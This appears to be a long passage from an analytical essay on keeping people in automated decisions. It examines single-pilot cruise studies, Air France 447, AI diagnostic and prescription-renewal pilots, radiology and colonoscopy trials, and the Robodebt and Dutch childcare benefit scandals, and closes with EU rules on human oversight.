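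1. The pilots check that the autopilot is on, that no system has a serious fault, and that they expect no trouble from weather or closed airspace.
2. They brief each other on the state of the plane, the route ahead and the airports they could divert to.
3. One of them rests for a segment of 120 to 150 minutes. The other stays strapped in and supervises the autopilot, as a human on the loop.
4. The resting pilot wakes, waits for the grogginess to pass, and hears what has happened. Both are then on duty again.

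If something goes wrong in the middle, the lone pilot ends the segment early and wakes the other.

To judge the risk, the researchers first described what a normal crew does: coordinating the flight, controlling the plane's movement, managing its path and dealing with emergencies. They then considered how about two dozen situations would change with one pilot missing. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, for example, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A pilot at the controls can grab a mask, but the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put a mask on in that time. The researchers could not tell whether that is feasible.

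### Two simulator experiments

In the first experiment, on sleep, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) put five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator, as described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep, and from 6:30 a.m. the first officer slept in the cockpit seat with electrodes on his face. Two crews completed a full 150-minute segment. In the simulation for the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

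The second, in an Airbus A350 simulator, examined decisions and workload. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, gave nine crews two flights each. On one, a passenger fell ill, recovered and then had a heart attack while the weather closed the nearest large airport. On the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other over the North Atlantic. This time it was the captain who rested, though he waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and did not sleep.

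Sleep inertia, the mental fog after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, but it affected the A320 crews less than might be expected. Crews whose first officer had just woken took 1.2 minutes on average to release the first fire extinguisher, compared with 1.0 minutes for crews who had been working together again for 40 minutes. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs. The pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had also woken from light sleep in the morning, which is easier than waking from deep sleep at night.

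In the A350, the returning captain was supposed to touch nothing and take no part in decisions for 15 minutes, but six of the nine captains joined in early during the hydraulic emergency. Several pilots called the waiting period artificial, and a captain is unlikely to sit idle beside a struggling colleague. A safety case that relies on the wait therefore depends on a rule that pilots will probably break.

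Fatigue in the pilot who stays awake may be the bigger problem. Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had slept badly beforehand and were not allowed coffee or snacks. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being alone from that of a very early start.

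Workload depended on the emergency. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots flying alone gave mental demand a median rating of 3.0 with the sick passenger and 7.9 with the hydraulic failures. Ratings for the hydraulic flight ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme. The autopilot kept working throughout, and pilots said the same failures would have been far harder to handle in an older Airbus.

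### Incapacity and the missing cross-check

In a normal airline cockpit, a second pilot can take over if the first collapses. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot.

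Under the manufacturers' plan, a second pilot is always on board, so the danger is that nobody wakes them in time. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacity. The researchers found no instrument that does as well. Eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses and changing light, and software that looks for odd inputs has little data during a cruise, when the pilot may touch nothing for a long time. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo planes usually have no flight attendants. The autopilot would keep the plane level in the meantime, so the delay matters mainly if something else goes wrong.

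Milder impairment is much more common. In a survey of European pilots, respondents noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect roughly one in 200 150-minute segments. The figure relies on respondents' memories and includes ordinary tiredness, but it leaves out cases that colleagues missed.

Pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, but the lone pilot may not leave the seat for up to two and a half hours. Participants in the A320 thought toilet breaks might be harder to manage than fatigue.

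Two pilots also catch each other's mistakes. In the A350, one first officer flying alone turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He found the error only when he and the captain went through the decision together. In another crew, the captain chose Lisbon after returning to the cockpit, and that crew also changed its mind.

The lone pilot also has to decide when to ask for help. In the scenario with the sick passenger, four of the nine pilots woke the captain early, while five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Some said they would have waited longer on a real flight. If an airline plans a route around these rest periods, cutting one short may force the plane to divert, so a first officer would have a strong reason to let the captain sleep.

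### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 shows how little time a crew may have when they must take over from automation. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots, and the captain had just gone to rest. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it could not fly without reliable airspeed readings. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the plane.

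Nothing else was wrong, and the speed readings returned within about a minute. If the pilots had held the plane level and left the engines alone, they would probably have been fine. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. When he lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and never worked out what was happening. The plane hit the ocean less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

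French investigators found in 2012 that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They had no practice either, because the autopilot did nearly all the flying at that height, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

Both sides of the argument about crew size can cite this accident. Two pilots were awake and the plane still crashed, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that the remedy is an autopilot that keeps working without speed readings, and pilots in the A350 experiment thought that aircraft's backups made such a failure very unlikely. Opponents of smaller crews can reply that the captain came back quickly and still could not understand the situation in time. The plane crashed four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, less than a third of the 15 minutes that the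 A350 experiment allowed for a pilot to recover from sleep.

### What the 2025 finding establishes

In June 2025 EASA published its conclusion that, with today's cockpit design, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Manufacturers had told the researchers that the new aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition and help the other pilot catch up after sleeping, but had not disclosed how. Rutten and colleagues repeatedly write that they therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work. The simulators had ordinary cockpits, so the experiments tested the plan without much of the equipment that is supposed to make it safe.

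Fourteen crews would have been too few to prove equal safety, whatever their results. By the same arithmetic as for loan decisions, showing that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free flights. No simulator programme could run that many flights, but airlines can. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and lightens their workload, and to use it first with two pilots awake. Over years of ordinary flights, airlines would then learn how often the system misses a drowsy pilot, while a second pilot is still there to notice.

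Some of the hazards, however, do not depend on secret equipment. Even with a better computer, pilots will still need time to become fully alert after waking (sleep inertia) and will still need to use the toilet. Manufacturers could shorten the segments, as many of the pilots suggested, but the sleeping pilot would then get less rest.

### Who wants what

The manufacturers argue that cruise is the quietest part of a flight, that automation already does most of the work, and that one pilot already flies alone while the other naps or uses the toilet. They also have a commercial interest in selling planes. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus had worked with Cathay Pacific on a version of the idea for the A350. An airline that could cross an ocean with two pilots instead of three or four would save a lot in wages, but only if the legal limits on each pilot's working hours were raised. Rutten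 and colleagues assumed those limits would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit.

Pilots' unions argue that two people should be at the controls at every stage of every flight. A pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* attributes the push for single-pilot flying to commercial interests. The International Transport Workers' Federation calls it "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, and warns that cabin crew, ground staff and controllers would be next. The unions have jobs to protect, and their warnings about losing the flight engineer did not come true. But a pilot flying alone would have no colleague in the cockpit to check every decision, as pilots still did after the flight engineer was removed.

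Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. But manufacturers were already working on the technology EASA found missing, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. In September 2026, developers showed the agency AI systems that help pilots make decisions, AVweb reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

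In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets with only one pilot. It cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The exemption was 40 years old and affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). These are small jets of an old design, so the decision is little evidence about modern airliners, but it shows that a regulator can require a second pilot again decades after allowing one to fly alone.

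### Mindell's argument and the missing crew

David Mindell, an engineer and historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses examples from deep-sea vehicles, spacecraft and aircraft to argue in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that progress towards full autonomy is a myth. In his account, automation usually moves people elsewhere or changes their jobs rather than removing them from a system. A Predator drone has nobody on board, but a pilot and a sensor operator control it from the ground, and analysts study the data it collects. Even a machine that acts alone follows choices its designers made earlier.

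Much of the cockpit's history fits this. The flight engineer's work went partly to the two pilots, partly to the engineers who programmed the warning systems, and partly to maintenance staff who now receive engine data from planes in flight. Many American flight engineers were junior pilots who eventually moved up to a seat at the controls. The crew has also stayed at two for more than four decades, which counts against the view that it will shrink steadily to zero.

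But the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer disappeared from new airliners, and airlines have not brought them back. Mindell is right that people remain somewhere in the system, but this is true of almost any machine, so it doesn't settle whether a person will make a particular decision. An engineer who wrote the software for a fuel warning shaped what the pilots will see years later, but takes no part in deciding what to do when the warning comes on over the Atlantic. A flight engineer would have been sitting behind the pilots, ready to operate the valves.

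## Medical diagnosis and prescriptions

Doctors still make many predictions that a simple formula could make at least as well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them by fixed rules, such as adding a set number of points for each symptom. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole and which psychiatric patients would improve. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

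William Grove and colleagues later collected 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

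A formula's main advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated 29 clinical psychologists, and most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they imitated. An expert can notice facts the formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a man who, judging by his habits, will almost certainly go to the cinema, until someone learns that he has just broken his leg. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that clinicians see too many such exceptions and overrule the formula when they should follow it.

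Clinicians kept the decision for decades anyway. Grove and Meehl listed some of the reasons in 1996, including fear of losing work and a feeling that treating patients by equation is dehumanising. People also quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Another reason was that the formulas saved very little work. A clinician still had to spend twenty minutes examining the patient and writing down the findings, and making the prediction took perhaps one minute more. AI can now gather some of this information too, by reading a photograph or questioning a patient.

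### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which treatment can often prevent if a doctor finds the damage early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes. The software then returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye doctor or to test again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

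Michael Abràmoff founded the company behind the test. He and his colleagues described the test's main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye damage at ten primary care sites, where staff new to the work had about four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of those enrolled, 819 had complete results.

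| Reading centre's verdict | Software: refer | Software: test again in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild damage (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild damage or none (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 90%. Before the trial began, the researchers had set minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. About 4% of the people the software cleared had the disease, and more than a quarter of its referrals were unnecessary. Neither error is usually disastrous, because the damage tends to progress slowly and an unnecessary referral leads to one extra appointment.

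The test looks for one disease in adults not already diagnosed with it. An eye doctor might also notice glaucoma, and a patient with a clear result may skip that visit. But many patients never make the visit at all. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to the AI test at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred. When most patients don't see the specialist, a test that misses one case in eight will still find more disease than referrals do.

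### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah began a more ambitious trial in January 2026, in which a chatbot made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, called Utah the first American state to allow this without a doctor. Prescribing normally requires a licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for one company for a limited time to test whether the rule should change.

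The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. Patients prove who they are, photograph the pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then either renews it for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note.

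The pilot opened with 192 permitted drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper. Most are routine treatments for chronic conditions, such as statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list excludes controlled substances and injections but includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding in some patients. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches.

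Under the original plan, a physician would approve the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy. Physicians would check the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they had gone to the pharmacy, and later a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state has tightened the first step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Physicians must now review 250 renewals for each group of drugs, and the office must approve the move to the next phase. Even 250 renewals without a mistake would only show that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%.

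After seven months, Doctronic's Utah pilot was still in its first phase, and a physician still reviewed every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Counting these second reviews, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it overly cautious 31% of the time.

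These physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the physician and the AI will probably both approve the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health records, which would help catch such omissions. Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, so the fair comparison is with a busy clinic rather than a thorough examination.

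The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no serious safety incident had come to the state's attention after about three months. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to assess the cases in which physicians and its AI disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

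Patients who are harmed can still sue, and Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Each renewal also goes out under a physician's name, which the state presents as proof that an accountable practitioner stands behind every order. But Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline physicians who had no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in the renewal was to be its named prescriber. Once the first phase ends, a physician may never see most of the renewals that carry their name. In that case the physician's oversight would be nominal, though the company would still have money at stake.

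The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The state refused to suspend the pilot but set up a joint working group with the board. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

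Utah went further in October, when it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company in the programme, Nolla Health, may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription, and they must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time before the checks become lighter. Doctronic's first term ran only to October 2026, and it needed a new state decision to continue.

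### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. American hospitals instead hired more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

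He was partly right about the images. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, and some matched radiologists at finding a particular problem. But most of the tools do one task, such as checking a scan for a stroke, while a radiologist looking for pneumonia may also find a tumour. In a study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans. They spend the rest on work such as advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and teaching. The number of scans has also risen as reading has become faster, so radiologists have stayed busy.

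Within radiology, reducing human work is easiest to test in breast screening, because every woman has the same examination and cancers eventually show up. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that system or to one in which AI first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, on riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas.

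| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the last row is a better test of whether screening missed dangerous ones. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the researchers could conclude that the AI system was not meaningfully worse. The AI system decided how many people looked at each scan, but a radiologist still looked at every scan and decided whether to call the woman back.

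### Whether a doctor improves on the AI

A Stockholm study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the AI without a radiologist. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from 55,581 women, and the radiologists didn't see the AI's result first. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and the AI alone found 246. Using a radiologist with the AI therefore found 15 more cancers than using the AI alone, or about one for every 3,700 women. Radiologists discussed every flagged scan before calling anyone back, so people still made the final decision.

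In other experiments, doctors using AI have done worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better alone, and to worsen them when the AI was.

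The Stockholm radiologists formed their opinions separately from the software, so a cancer would be missed only if both missed it. The doctors in Goh's experiment had to decide when to believe the AI, and they often kept their own incorrect diagnoses. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so it is probably harder for a doctor to improve on them in written cases.

But a written case contains facts that somebody has already gathered and sorted. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of an illness and asked them to work out what was wrong. The AI models in the study could identify a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The people consulting the models left out details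 or misunderstood the replies. These were older models, and a newer one might ask better questions, but it would still depend on what the patient chose to tell it, as Doctronic's chatbot does.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Keeping a doctor as a safeguard works only if the doctor stays skilled. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

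In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it (22.4%). The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

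Deskilling might explain why the doctors found fewer adenomas without AI than before, but the study was observational, and other things changed over the same months. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved before AI was introduced. Since this kind of software usually raises detection in randomised trials, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, a habit that regular practice without AI might prevent. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and then compare how all the doctors perform without it.

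### Liability, payment and patients' wishes

The eye test could make a decision without a doctor because the task was narrow and a laboratory could count the errors. But clinics needed more than accuracy before they would use it. Abràmoff's company accepts liability for the software's mistakes when clinics use it as directed, so family doctors who cannot read retinal photographs don't have to answer for the software's readings. Most radiology software is sold as an aid, which leaves the radiologist who signs the report responsible. That radiologist has good reason to check everything, so the hospital saves little.

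In the United States, the law and payment rules also favour keeping the radiologist. A practice that removed the physician would break federal law, which requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and would lose the fee that insurers pay for the interpretation. Sweden's public health service pays its radiologists salaries, so it benefits directly if they need to read fewer scans. The eye test got its own American billing code only in 2021, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, then paid about $45 per test. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for such tests by mid-2023 in a large insurance database, though some 38 million Americans have diabetes. Clinics also had to buy a camera and fit the test into a visit.

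Patients' wishes vary with the task. In a survey of 11,004 Americans in late 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 60% would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. But 65% would want AI to help screen them for skin cancer, while 79% would not want a chatbot for mental health support. People's behaviour may have changed faster than their stated opinions. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Most were seeking advice, which gives ChatGPT much less control over their treatment than letting it prescribe would.

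Some medical decisions depend on the patient's values, so no lab test can show whether they are right. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI to decide whether doctors should try to restart their hearts in various situations. The participants agreed with its decisions 87% of the time. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human proxies, usually relatives, get a patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases, but it tested them differently. Some participants could imagine the AI acting for them if a person signed off on its decision, but a patient who needed the AI to decide would be unable to correct it.

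## Government decisions about benefits

People who claim benefits can apply to only one government, which also runs the software and writes the rules for appeals. Australia and the Netherlands both used automation to recover benefits they believed they had overpaid, and both demanded money from people who did not owe it. Australia had removed officials from most of the decisions, but in the Netherlands the harm went on for years even though officials were still involved.

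### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The department compared the earnings that people on benefits had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the employers' figures often covered a whole year. The software bridged the gap by averaging:

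1. It picked out people whose employers had reported more than they had declared.
2. It sent them a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference.
3. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or simply confirmed the employer's total, it divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from the averaged figure and demanded any excess back, often with a 10% penalty.

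Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit. In a simplified example, someone in her position earns $26,000 from July to December and nothing from January to June. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the averaged figure |
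|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights) | $2,000 | $1,000 | none claimed | – |
| January to June (13 fortnights) | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $200 |

The student was entitled to every dollar, but the software would calculate an overpayment of $300 in each of 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total, and the penalty would bring the demand to $4,290.

Averaging is certain to be right only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and few people who work while on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the later inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of young people who had earnings while on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit. More than 80% of people whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

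### The checks the department removed

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only prompted an official to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduced the official inquiry's account of the old process. Officials picked the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

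Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this investigating. They had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients got in touch, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

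Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years, which would have taken 43 years at that pace. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and most of the saving depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department had little financial reason to pay for checks that mainly protected the people who received the notices.

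### What the courts and the Royal Commission found

Newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts by January 2017, but the scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded Amato's case in the Federal Court. Before then, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals had repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that one in 2,000 debts reached the tribunal. That is about 400 of the 794,000 debts he counted.

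According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund that money and paid a further $112 million to settle a class action. Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a mistake is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

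The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, was harsher in July 2023, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in a second department, Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said, falsely, that how the government assessed income would not change. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services defended the scheme with a new legal opinion that cited no legislation or case law.

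The inquiry's documents enabled the victims to reopen their case and allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled that claim too, and Justice Beach (2026) approved the settlement of up to $548.5 million in June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It also covers some bereaved people, because many documented deaths were connected to the debts. The scheme was meant to save money, but it has cost up to $660 million in settlements, on top of the refunds.

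### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, and officials check later whether they were entitled to it. After a television report in 2013 about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a crackdown on fraud.

The same year, the authority introduced a risk model, which Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and gave new ones a risk score between 0 and 1. One of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for the scores.

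Officials used the model to select whom to examine, then decided themselves what happened next. They often stopped payments before asking for evidence. They also read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €9,000 towards a €10,000 childcare bill and could not prove they had paid the remaining €1,000, officials could demand all €9,000 back. They labelled many parents as fraudulent or grossly negligent, which barred those parents from an ordinary repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

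Many victims came under suspicion whatever their score, because officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated every parent who used them as a suspect. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority for its treatment of 232 families who had used a single agency. That year one of the authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised managers that they had acted wrongly in that case and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice.

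A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

The Dutch officials had real oversight, since they could read a file, ask questions and find in the parent's favour. But their instructions and the prevailing reading of the law pushed them towards harsh decisions, and the score led them to expect fraud. A similar official in Robodebt would have helped only if they had been free to reject the averaged figure.

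### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping a benefit does. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The last exception matters most for benefits, because a government that wants to automate a decision can pass such a law. The Netherlands already allows automated decisions that are necessary for a public task, as long as they don't involve profiling.

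The word "solely" also leaves room for the token reviewer that the legal scholar Ben Green warned about. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had no remedy, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

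The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that relies on a risk score, even if an official is involved. It is less clear whether it applies when the score only selects files for a check. A check that takes an official ten minutes and doesn't interrupt payments probably has no significant effect on the claimant. If the office stops payments as soon as the software selects someone, as Dutch officials often did, the score has a large effect before an official has made any decision. The judgment also did not define "strongly". If officials follow the score in 95% of cases, they might be deferring to it, or the score might usually be right.

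### What the AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority.

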